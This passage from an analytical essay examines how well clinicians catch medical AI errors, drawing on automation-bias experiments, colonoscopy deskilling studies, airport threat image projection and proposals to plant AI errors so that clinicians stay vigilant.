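Few experiments have varied the AI's reliability and observed how clinicians respond to its errors. *Expertise modulates automation bias and sentinel behavior in human-AI collaborative diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did both, and was in revision at *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2026. Its 14 participants looked for pneumoperitoneum, free air in the abdomen that usually means a perforated bowel and needs urgent surgery. Six were paediatric radiologists with an average of 16 years' experience, three were neonatologists (specialists in newborn care) with 10 years, and five were radiology residents with two.

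Each participant read 125 abdominal X-rays of newborns, 40 of which showed free air, in two sessions six weeks apart. They read 41 of the X-rays with no AI, 40 with a reliable AI and 44 with a corrupted one. The researchers gave both AIs the same architecture but trained the corrupted one on wrong labels, so it mistook drains, other devices and gas elsewhere in the abdomen for free air. Nobody told the participants there were two AIs.

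| Clinicians | Accepted the reliable AI's errors | Accepted the corrupted AI's errors | Accuracy with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology residents | 52.0% (13 of 25) | 18.3% (22 of 120) | 85.9% |
| Neonatologists | 33.3% (5 of 15) | 8.3% (6 of 72) | 85.4% |
| Paediatric radiologists | 20.0% (6 of 30) | 14.6% (21 of 144) | 90.2% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the reliable AI induced automation bias in trainees, while the flawed one prompted heightened watchfulness ("sentinel behavior") in experts. They call the second claim hypothesis-generating because it is based on only three neonatologists.

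In the table, acceptance of errors fell by 34 percentage points among residents (the least experienced group), 25 among neonatologists and 5 among paediatric radiologists (the most experienced). This gives little support to the idea that only experts are watchful.

It is also doubtful that the AI's reliability caused the change. Every participant saw a given X-ray with the same system, so the two columns of errors come from different patients. The reliable AI was wrong on only five X-rays (25 readings by five residents), and the corrupted AI on 24. The reliable AI's errors were probably on hard images, as real software's errors tend to be, whereas the corrupted AI made the errors its false training had taught it, including on X-rays that a specialist might find easy.

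The whole gap could arise because the five X-rays that the reliable AI got wrong were unusually hard. In Lee and colleagues' statistical model, the log-odds of a correct answer varied much more between X-rays (variance 3.83) than between readers (0.15). An X-ray one standard deviation (√3.83, or about 1.96) harder than average divides the odds of a correct answer by *e*^1.96, or about 7. If clinicians get an average X-ray right 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1), they would get the harder one right about 56% of the time. The 14 clinicians were right in 66% of their readings of the five X-rays the AI got wrong.

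If the corrupted AI had made clinicians unusually watchful, they should have been more accurate when it was wrong than when they worked without AI. Overall, they answered correctly in 287 of the 336 readings where it was wrong (85%), compared with an average of about 88% without AI on the 41 other X-rays. Only the neonatologists did better when the corrupted AI was wrong (91.7%) than without AI (85.4%), and that comparison also involves different X-rays. Participants who ignored the corrupted AI would have produced similar results.

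The reading times support the same conclusion. All groups took longer when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed: 1.95 times as long for neonatologists, 1.77 for paediatric radiologists and 1.49 for residents, with no significant difference between the groups. But the statistical model's baseline estimates imply that disagreeing took about 2.4 times as long as agreeing when the AI was reliable, and only about 1.3 times as long when it was corrupted. Clinicians rejected the corrupted AI's answers with relatively little hesitation, either because they had stopped taking it seriously or because its mistakes were easy to see. Clinicians on high alert would be expected to deliberate more.

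Which of those explanations is possible depends on the order of the X-rays. If the two systems' cases were mixed, participants could not tell which system they were looking at, so any distrust would have spread to both and the difference would have to come from the X-rays themselves. If the cases came in separate blocks, distrust of the corrupted system could have built up within its block. Lee and colleagues do not say in their project summary which arrangement they used, although they interpret the reading times as showing that participants adjusted their trust during the session.

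The corrupted AI is a poor stand-in for a hospital product. It detected 40% of the X-rays with free air and correctly cleared 47% of those without it, so it was wrong more than half the time. Clinicians learn to distrust such a system, but that is weak evidence of how they would respond to one that misses a cancer every 1,667 examinations.

On six X-rays the corrupted AI reported no free air in a baby who had it. Residents accepted that answer in 5 of 30 readings, while the neonatologists and paediatric radiologists rejected it in all 54 of theirs. The residents did no worse than the paediatric radiologists on false alarms (18.9% and 19.4% accepted). With only six X-rays the pattern is very uncertain, but it would matter if it held up, because a wrongly reassured resident may delay surgery on a perforated bowel. The specialists' perfect record may not extend to other errors of omission. The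 experienced NHS readers overlooked most of the cancers that real software had missed, although those were probably much harder to see.

### After a caught error

A reader who has just caught the software in a mistake will presumably check it more closely for a while. The simulator experiment supports this indirectly, since participants whose automated routine regularly became less reliable for a time stayed better at detecting failures. Evans and colleagues also mention laboratory work in which a short run of displays with frequent targets changed how people then searched for rare ones. Neither result shows how many examinations a radiologist would stay careful for.

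*How Can I Trust You?* hypothesizes that drivers monitor an automated car more closely as soon as it fails, then gradually relax as it works properly again. Previous studies have conflicting results on whether early or late failures damage trust more, possibly because they measured trust differently.

Suppose catching an error kept a mammogram reader more alert for the next 200 examinations. The software would have about an 11% chance of missing another cancer in those 200, so her extra alertness would usually fade before the next miss. She would then have to catch that miss without it to become more alert again. Natural errors are too rare to keep readers alert in a screening programme unless the effect of catching one lasts for months. This is why some researchers want to plant errors.

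People can also be too cautious. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, they often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expect automation to be flawless and react strongly when it isn't. Distrust is warranted when an aid's reliability is below roughly 70 to 75%, because using it may then be worse than having no aid. Screening software is well above that level on cancers, so distrusting it there quickly becomes harmful.

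Software that finds 90% of cancers correctly marks nine for every one it misses. Extra caution therefore reduces missed cancers only if the reader's catch rate (the share of the software's misses she finds) rises by more than nine times as many percentage points as her false override rate (the share of its correct marks she dismisses). If her catch rate rose from 39% to 57%, wrongly dismissing an additional 2% of the correct marks would cancel the gain.

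How a reader becomes more cautious therefore matters more than how much. After the software misses a cancer, she might search unmarked mammograms more thoroughly. This takes more time and may lead her to recall more healthy women, but she still benefits from all of the software's detections. If she instead decides the software is unreliable and starts to discount its marks, she may miss more cancers than before. Surveys of trust would not distinguish between these two responses.

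### Agreement over years of use

Very few studies have followed clinicians' agreement with an AI over months or years of real work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) compared software output with radiologists' reports on more than 50,000 CT scans. The scans came from a large academic health system that introduced the software, which detects pulmonary embolism, at eight sites between 2019 and 2022.

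In the first year, radiologists rejected the software's finding in nearly 30% of the scans it flagged as showing a clot. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then stayed roughly level. When the software found no clot, radiologists diagnosed one in 2% to 3% of scans throughout.

The fall in rejections could reflect complacency or better judgement. The answer depends on how many of the flags were false, which cannot be determined from the records because they contain no diagnosis independent of the radiologist and the software. If 12% of flags were false, radiologists began by dismissing many real clots and learned to stop. If 30% were false, they began with about the right amount of scepticism and now accept around 18 false alarms in every 100 flags. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say they cannot distinguish learning from automation bias, and that fear of liability for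 a missed clot may also have pushed radiologists to agree with the software.

Repeat scans give only a hint of whether radiologists were right to reject the software's flags. About 26 patients with a rejected flag had another scan within 30 days. On that scan, the radiologist and the software agreed that 65% of them had no clot and 31% had one, though some of these clots may have formed after the first scan.

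The vendor also improved the interface, the group of radiologists changed from year to year, and figures for the fifth year can only come from the sites that started first. Individual radiologists' rejection rates also diverged. Among those who disagreed most (the 95th percentile), rejection of flagged scans fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50%. The median radiologist's rate fell from around 20% to zero. That zero may partly reflect small numbers, since the median radiologist read only five or six of these scans a month and would see about seven flags a year. At a true rejection rate of 12%, four in ten such radiologists would reject none in a given year.

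The steady 2% to 3% is mildly reassuring about errors of omission. With the software in place, about 15% of the clots radiologists diagnosed were on scans it had not flagged, so they evidently kept looking. But the typical radiologist's rate declined even though the overall rate did not. The steady overall rate also implies that radiologists kept catching the same share of the clots the software missed only if the software's miss rate stayed the same and the radiologists' additional diagnoses were correct.

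These radiologists also worked under conditions that should make complacency less likely than in breast screening. For the median radiologist, 99.7% of the alerts arrived after she had opened the scan, so she usually began reading without the software's answer. Radiologists also disagreed with the software more often. In 1.6% of scans, they diagnosed a clot that it had not flagged, which is more than 25 times as often as a mammogram reader in the example would see a cancer that the software had missed.

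## Does working with AI erode the skill needed to check it?

Unlike a clinician whose attention has slipped, one who has lost the skill cannot search carefully even when prompted. Testing for that loss requires records of clinicians' unaided work from before and after they began using the AI.

Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, because endoscopy units already record a suitable measure, the adenoma detection rate (ADR). This is the share of examinations in which an endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Endoscopists remove the adenomas they find, and patients of those with higher ADRs are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Breast radiologists have no equivalent measure available as quickly, because many of the cancers they miss are found only years later.

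### Three studies of colonoscopy without AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres in a trial of polyp-detection software. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. From late 2021 the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before it arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, while the endoscopists were getting used to the software. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

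Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a single Japanese centre that had installed AI detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms. They matched patients examined with AI from 2021 to 2023 to similar patients examined without it, 2,356 in each group. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53. Those with an adenoma detection rate of at least 25% before the software was installed counted as high detectors, and the rest as low detectors. The researchers tracked each group of endoscopists with a running total that rises while detection is better than a reference level and falls while it is worse. In examinations without AI, the high detectors kept improving and the low detectors showed no significant change.

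In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, performing 5,013 colonoscopies in all. They measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's national quality registry uses this measure in place of the adenoma detection rate (ADR) because it needs no laboratory result. Among the six experienced endoscopists, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before AI.

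| | Poland (Budzyń and colleagues) | Japan (Okumura and colleagues) | Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 53, no novices | 13, six of them experienced |
| Study period | 6 months | 3 years | About 3.5 years |
| AI during the later unaided examinations | Still in use on other days | Still in use in other rooms | Withdrawn |
| Measure | ADR | ADR | Polyps of 5 mm or more |
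| Detection without AI | Fell by 6 points | Rose among high detectors, no significant change among low detectors | No significant change |

The Polish and Norwegian studies share an author, Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo, so the disagreement is not between rival camps.

### The fall in Poland

The reported fall comes from comparing patients examined without AI in the autumn of 2021 with patients examined without AI the following winter, and other things besides the software had changed in between. After the software arrived, the date of the examination decided which patients had AI, but the fall was not measured by comparing those two groups.

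Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 eligible examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload, not the AI, may have lowered detection. But those figures count only diagnostic colonoscopies. If the extra patients filled slots previously used for screening, the endoscopists may have been no busier than before, and the change in patients would be a bigger concern than workload.

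Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the odds ratio, from 0.70 to 0.69. But the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some confounding probably remains and finds it unclear whether every patient in the later group went through the random allocation. She also notes that the study has no data on withdrawal times. Endoscopists inspect the bowel mainly while pulling the instrument back out, so hurrying this step could lower the adenoma detection rate (ADR) without any loss of skill.

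With the software running, the adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 25.3% (186 of 734), which is also lower than the 28.4% the endoscopists achieved before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same product raised ADR by about 20% in relative terms, and a gain of that size would have raised 28.4% to about 34%. If the winter patients had fewer adenomas, ADR would be low both with and without the software, as it was. The same pattern could appear if the endoscopists searched less carefully whether or not the software was running, and the software made up part of the loss.

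Among patients with at least one adenoma, the average number found hardly changed (1.91 before and 1.92 after). Less thorough searching would probably lower this number too, whereas a change in which patients were examined might not. This is only weak evidence against less thorough searching, because the confidence interval extends about a third of an adenoma in either direction.

The fall was also uneven. The five female endoscopists' combined ADR dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The women account for about two thirds of the drop in detections. Shazia Siddique of the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, interprets the study as showing that the best performers declined most. Rates did fall furthest at the two centres where they were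 initially highest. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean as a possible reason, because an unusually good three months tends to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why the fall was concentrated in those two centres, but not why the average for all four fell, since the researchers did not pick the centres for their high rates.

Osmani also doubts that someone with more than 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and wonders whether the endoscopists had only changed their habits. Their limited exposure to AI supports his doubt. The 734 examinations with AI average about 39 per endoscopist, which is very little lost practice for someone who has done thousands of colonoscopies, although they may have done others with AI during the familiarisation period or in screening.

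If the fall at these four centres was real, a similar effect could have biased earlier randomised trials. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI may have lowered detection in the trials' unaided arms, which would have exaggerated the benefit of AI. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial's unaided arm had used AI.

In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) compared 42 American veterans' hospitals that received the software with 97 that did not. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the hospitals with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. Because the comparison hospitals did not have the devices, the gain is unlikely to reflect a loss of skill in the comparison group from using AI. But the study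 did not measure how endoscopists who used AI performed without it, and Dominitz and colleagues call deskilling undetermined.

### How reassuring are the other two studies?

The Japanese study had no group of endoscopists who worked without AI throughout. People can improve over three years for other reasons, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that this could hide a loss of skill. Sorting endoscopists by their initial ADR also makes the result for low detectors harder to interpret. Some of them will have had a low initial rate by chance, and their rates should have risen afterwards. Because the low detectors showed no significant change, a small decline in their skill remains possible. The improvement among high detectors is more persuasive, since regression to the mean would have lowered their rates.

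Henry and East raise a different problem in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggesting that the software may distract endoscopists by drawing their attention to trivial growths. They note that endoscopists found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers in patients examined without AI, and that the rate of invasive cancer was more than double that in the AI group. In the *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answers that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for the software to make much difference, and that the gap more likely reflects unmeasured differences between patients.

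That answer is plausible, but if matching failed to balance the groups for cancer, it may have failed for adenomas too. A constant imbalance would not affect the deskilling finding, which depends on the trend within the group without AI rather than on a comparison between the groups. But if sicker patients increasingly went to the rooms without AI, detection there could have held steady while the endoscopists' searching got worse.

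The journal's editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from one centre and that the research team included developers of the software. It misreports the Polish study, saying that the fall occurred especially among less experienced endoscopists after AI was removed. All 19 endoscopists in that study were experienced, and the software was still in use.

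The Norwegian study does not rule out a moderate decline. Among the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting rate of 28.3%, that interval covers anything from a five-point drop to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland, to a rise to about 31%. The Polish interval, 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps with the Norwegian one, and a rough test of the difference between the two odds ratios gives a *p* value of about 0.07. The two studies' results may therefore be closer than their conclusions suggest.

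The Norwegian and Polish studies also used different measures. Pedersen and colleagues left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, which count towards ADR if they are adenomas. If the Polish endoscopists mainly missed tiny adenomas, a similar loss in Norway would not have shown up. Such a loss would also matter less to patients than the six-point fall in ADR suggests, because small adenomas seldom become dangerous. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per examination was the same in both periods (0.06), and endoscopists found six cancers in the first and eight in the second. But the Polish data include only about 90 advanced adenomas, so a modest fall in their detection could have gone unnoticed.

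Another reason for caution is that Norway's experienced endoscopists may never have relied on the software, since their detection rate did not rise while it was on. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that early-career ones tended to respond to every alert, while mid-career ones kept the software in the background as a check. Most late-career ones found the false alarms distracting and stopped using it. Endoscopists who ignore the alerts are still practising the unaided task, so their later performance is weak evidence of what reliance does. By the same reasoning, the very experienced Polish endoscopists should have been among the least likely to become dependent, although 13 interviews are too few to predict that with confidence.

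### Lost skill or less effort

An endoscopist's performance without AI can fall because she no longer recognises what she used to, or because she has stopped looking as hard. Both count as deskilling, but a loss of effort should be much easier to reverse than a loss of recognition.

Budzyń and colleagues' own explanation is that people who continually use decision support may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when polyp-detection software was running, and a mammography study in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. A habit of waiting for the software to mark a polyp could persist when the software is off.

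The timing of the tests may explain why Poland and Norway differ. The Polish endoscopists were still switching between days with and without AI when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian tests came after the software was removed. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any deskilling may wear off once people stop using AI. This fits both results, but the Japanese endoscopists also switched between working with and without AI for three years, and their detection without it did not decline. Either something about that centre protected them or the Polish fall had another cause.

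Comparing the first few dozen examinations after AI is withdrawn with later ones would help distinguish a lapse in effort from a loss of skill. A lapse in effort should disappear quickly, while lost skill should return only with practice, and the loss should be greater the longer a person has used AI. Pedersen and colleagues report a single average for the whole period after withdrawal, which could hide a brief dip at the start.

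Lasting loss of skill is more plausible over longer periods. In the correspondence on the Polish study (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori point to aviation, where heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. They call their own findings hypothesis-generating and say the field needs high-quality clinical studies to determine whether the effect is real.

In a letter in the same exchange, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues object to treating the fall as a plain loss. Endoscopists who can count on the software to spot polyps may focus on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. Van de Sande and colleagues call this "skill reallocation" and say it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong. This may well happen, but the Polish data do not show it. Budzyń and colleagues had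 no measure of how well the endoscopists exposed the lining or how long they spent on it, so they could not have detected an improvement there that offset the fall in adenoma detection.

### Trainees

None of the three studies covers beginners, the group at risk of never-skilling. The Norwegian study required endoscopists to have done at least 100 colonoscopies, and the Japanese one excluded patients examined by novices. *Educational strategies for clinical supervision of artificial intelligence use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) describes another risk, "mis-skilling", in which a trainee learns the AI's mistakes as if they were correct.

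In a 2026 perspective described in JMIR, Liu and colleagues propose three routes to never-skilling, in which students fail to develop a skill in the first place. The AI may supply answers before students have learned to reason their way to them. Students may not learn when an output needs verifying. They may also lose the habit of monitoring their own reasoning and noticing when they are unsure. The second and third routes bear directly on oversight, because a doctor could reason well through an ordinary case and still not know when to doubt the software.

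Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov of Sheba Medical Center in Israel, writing in the same correspondence, describe how this could happen in endoscopy. Skilled endoscopists learn to move their eyes systematically over the bowel wall. Trainees who wait for the software's cues may never learn to do this, and the software does not warn them if they have left part of the lining unexposed or withdrawn the endoscope too fast. Those who replied agreed that the effect on less experienced endoscopists matters, but said that the evidence was still scarce.

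AI helps trainees while it is running. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, five trainees had an adenoma detection rate of 51.5% with AI and 27.2% without it. The study was not randomised and included only 114 of their procedures, 33 of them with AI, so the real gap may be much smaller. A training programme that looked only at the rate with AI would think these trainees excellent. According to the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, an editorial on the American study warns that the software may act as a crutch that hides a lack of skill until someone takes it away.

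AI may also teach clinicians by giving them feedback. An endoscopist who overlooks a polyp normally never finds out. If the software marks it while it is still in view, she learns at once what she missed, and over a few hundred examinations she may see many subtle growths that she would otherwise have overlooked. Whether she learns from them probably depends on whether she was searching for herself when the software marked them. An interviewee quoted by JMIR similarly sees deskilling where AI replaces mental effort and signs of improvement where AI requires it.

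Some results suggest that working with AI can build skill. Okumura's team suggests that endoscopists with high detection rates may have carried over skill from their examinations with AI to those without. Their reply also cites a retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues (2025), which reports that using detection software in initial training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. This counts against never-skilling only if the improvement holds when the trainees work without the software.

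Norway's seven less experienced endoscopists provide a closer test, and their results show neither lasting benefit nor clear harm. All seven found polyps more often with AI than before it, so the software helped them. After its removal, their combined rate was 36.3%, up from 31.9% before AI, but nearly all of that rise came from a change in each endoscopist's share of the examinations, not from learning. Three who had started with below-average rates did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, so the final figure gives more weight to colleagues who had been better from the start. If each of the seven had kept the same rate as before AI, the combined figure would still have risen to 35.8%.

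So after about 100 colonoscopies with AI, these endoscopists' detection rate was roughly where it had begun, though with considerable uncertainty, since the confidence interval allows for a fall to about 27% or a rise to about 39%. By the last phase they had also gained an average of 17 months' experience, and they might have improved in that time without AI. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study that makes this less likely, in which Schult and colleagues found that trainees' detection stayed level after their first 300 colonoscopies. AI could therefore do the most good or harm in the earliest period, when trainees improve fastest.

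Pedersen and colleagues conclude that hospitals deploying the software should prioritize trainees and early-career endoscopists. Their data support this for the patients examined that day, but do not establish that it is good for training. Jason Dominitz wonders in GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* whether trainees will learn to look for green boxes rather than polyps. The veterans' health system has nevertheless decided to buy the software for all its facilities, so it will soon have few endoscopists training without access to it to serve as a comparison.

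Some loss of skill may be acceptable. Grover argues on Substack that insisting on manual performance is inefficient where a safe, regulated automated alternative exists, and that educators should decide which skills to let go and which to keep at a baseline level. That is reasonable for skills nobody will need again, but a hospital that relies on endoscopists to notice what the software misses still needs them to be able to detect polyps.

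### Radiology and pathology

Outside colonoscopy, concern about skill loss still rests mostly on reasoning and analogy. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and accepted studies from any specialty that measured unaided performance after exposure to AI, but the review's only evidence of skill loss comes from the Polish colonoscopy study. Sánchez rates that evidence as a signal, meaning it suggests a hypothesis without establishing it. The review is a poor guide to how much other evidence exists, because the selection of studies was not exhaustive and Sánchez did not weigh the Japanese or Norwegian results.

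Radiology's long-term records cannot show whether working with AI erodes unaided skill. The pulmonary embolism study covers only scans that the software also analysed, so it cannot show how many clots the radiologists would have found alone. Reader studies in which each clinician works both with and without AI allow a limited test of whether using AI affects later unaided work. If the order is random, researchers can compare the unaided accuracy of clinicians who started with AI with that of clinicians who had not yet used it. A difference would show that a few sessions can alter unaided performance, but not what years of routine use would do.

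AI may also take away more practice in pathology and radiology than in colonoscopy. An endoscopist using polyp-detection software still steers the instrument and watches the whole video. Software that reports normal mammograms by itself, or classifies routine cells before a pathologist looks, removes those cases from the clinician's work altogether, so clinicians in these fields could lose more skill than the colonoscopy studies suggest.

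### From unaided detection to catching errors

How well clinicians perform without AI matters when the software is unavailable, such as during a cyber-attack, an example Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire gives in the Science Media Centre reactions. When the software is working, hospitals need to know how often clinicians catch its errors, which none of the three studies measured.

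Clinicians' ability to detect disease unaided is related to their ability to catch an AI's errors, since an endoscopist who cannot recognise a growth will not find it when the software leaves it unmarked. Radiology residents accepted more of a reliable AI's errors than specialists did, which is consistent with this. But the same fall in unaided detection can come with very different changes in the share of the AI's errors that clinicians catch.

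Suppose the software marks 85 of 100 adenomas and misses 15. An endoscopist working alone would find 70, including 8 of the 15. After a year with AI, she would find only 56 alone, a fall of one fifth, which is about the same relative fall as in Poland. If the software marks all 14 that she no longer finds, she can still catch 8 of the 15 it misses, and patients lose nothing while it is running. If the software misses six of those 14, she can catch only 2 of the 15, even though her unaided detection rate is 56% in both cases.

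The kind of adenoma she stops finding therefore matters more than the number. She might lose practice mainly at finding the growths the software marks, since it doesn't help her with the others. But subtle growths require the most careful searching, so they may be the first she misses when she searches less.

Sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancer, are an obvious place to look for deskilling. The American study found no improvement in their detection with AI, so patients still depend heavily on the endoscopist to find them. The Polish researchers did not count them in ADR, to match the studies that had linked ADR to later cancer. In their reply to Levartovsky and Kopylov, they agree that deskilling could be greater if these lesions were included, because finding them takes more mental effort.

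Even measuring how often endoscopists working without AI find exactly the growths that the software misses would only estimate their catch rate with the AI running. An endoscopist using the AI may search less than she could, as the NHS mammogram readers appeared to do. Endoscopy units could count the growths she removes that the software never marked, but they would need to examine the same patient a second time to find the growths that both missed.

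## Can planted errors keep clinicians alert?

A hospital seldom knows which of the AI's errors its clinicians have missed, and clinicians see too few errors to stay wary. Planted errors could help with both problems. The hospital puts a known error into the AI's output, records whether the clinician notices, and tells her immediately. Airports already plant fake threats for the same purpose. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024), Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter argue that vigilance alone is an unreliable safeguard and suggest design strategies to strengthen it.

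### Airport screening

Most airport screeners will rarely, if ever, see a real bomb in a passenger's bag. Threat image projection (TIP) software therefore inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of real bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it inserted one. If it did, she examines the bag again without the false weapon; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. The software also alerts her when she misses a planted weapon. Screeners know about the system, and EU rules require extra training for those whose hit rate, the share of planted weapons they find, is too low.

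*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of records from one airport, covering 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. Hit rates rose over the four years. The screeners may have become better at finding weapons, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport kept up to 90% of them from one year to the next. All of the screeners worked with planted images, so the records cannot show whether the practice improved their detection of real weapons.

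In these records, a screener's TIP hit rate did predict how well they found real prohibited items. Auditors tried to smuggle such items past the same screeners in 1,184 covert tests, and the screeners found 79% of them. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the smuggled item.

TIP gave the researchers no usable data on false alarms, so they could not tell whether a screener was better at recognising threats or just quicker to suspect any bag. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment that could distinguish the two. Seventy-one professional screeners searched images of bags, of which either one in eight or one in two held a threat. When threats were common, the screeners found more of them but also flagged more harmless bags. Buser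 attributes this to screeners being more ready to report a threat, not better at recognising one. The effect took about 20 minutes of screening to develop, even though she had told the screeners how common threats would be.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether planted targets could replace the second reader in breast screening. Their participants, mostly undergraduates, searched artificial images for simulated tumours. In one arrangement, two people read each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person made the initial reading, and the researchers added enough images with targets to raise the share containing one from 4% to 44%. With the more realistic tumours, the added targets probably raised the hit rate, but they also nearly tripled false alarms, to about 20%. Participants were no better at telling tumours from background,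 and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their result is a good reason not to plant targets at such a high rate. It is weaker evidence about planting one per 100 examinations, which should cause fewer false alarms but may also help less.

### How a hospital could plant an error

One method attaches a false AI output to a current patient's examination. The software analyses a mammogram as usual and stores its real result, but the radiologist sees a false one, such as a mark on normal tissue. After she records a provisional judgement, and before she can sign the report, the system reveals the change, displays the real result and requires her to look again.

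The other method uses an archived examination with a known lesion that the AI appears to miss. Evans and colleagues built most of what this requires when they slipped old mammograms into the work of 14 radiologists. With AI added, the steps would be:

1. Staff choose an old mammogram showing a confirmed cancer and give it a fictitious name, identity number and history.
2. They hide any mark the software makes on the cancer, so the examination looks like one the AI has cleared.
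3. The radiologist reads it among her ordinary cases.
4. When she tries to file a report, the system stops it, tells her that the case was a plant and shows her the cancer.
5. The system logs her answer and removes the fictitious patient, so that nothing enters a medical record.

Evans and colleagues did not need the second step because they were not studying AI errors. They also told radiologists that a case was planted only when the radiologist tried to enter an abnormal report, so anyone who missed a planted cancer never found out. A scheme to keep clinicians alert would also have to intercept normal reports on planted cases.

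Archived cases are better for measurement because the hospital knows the right answer. With a current patient, it knows only that it changed the AI's output. If it hides a mark that was a false alarm, a radiologist who reports nothing is correct, but the hospital may not learn this until a biopsy or years of follow-up. Hiding a mark is also riskier than adding a false one, because a radiologist who has just judged a mammogram normal may be reluctant to change her mind when the mark is revealed. Adding a false mark for a current patient is easier to defend, but it tests only errors of commission, and the NHS readers in the eye-tracking experiment did worse with AI when a mark was missing, not when one was false.

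Both methods need a pause between the clinician's judgement and any action on it. Radiology and pathology allow one, as does a physician's review of an AI-drafted reply, provided that the system restores the original text before anything reaches the patient. Live colonoscopy doesn't, since the endoscopist may have moved past a polyp before the system reveals that it hid the box marking it. Recorded video could still be used for training.

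### Training before use

The best evidence for showing people an AI's failures before they rely on it comes from experiments in Berlin with a simulated spacecraft. When the life-support system developed a fault, an automated aid sounded an alarm and proposed a diagnosis. Participants could check both against the raw readings.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) warned all 24 engineering students in their study that the diagnostic aid could fail. During practice, half of the students saw it miss two faults out of ten, while it worked perfectly for the rest. When it first missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only been warned overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen it fail. At the next miss, the figures were 22% and 18%. Experiencing a single failure seems to have made the first group more alert, which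 the warning alone had not done.

The practice did not protect students against a different type of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of them accepted it, and the groups barely differed. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent. Radiologists who train only on false marks may therefore be no better at finding unmarked cancers.

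In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), 88 engineering students used a similar aid, which eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail accepted that diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one earlier failure. Among students who worked with the aid for two hours, those who saw a failure at the start checked 97% of the relevant readings before accepting its later, correct diagnoses, and the others checked 92%. But five of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

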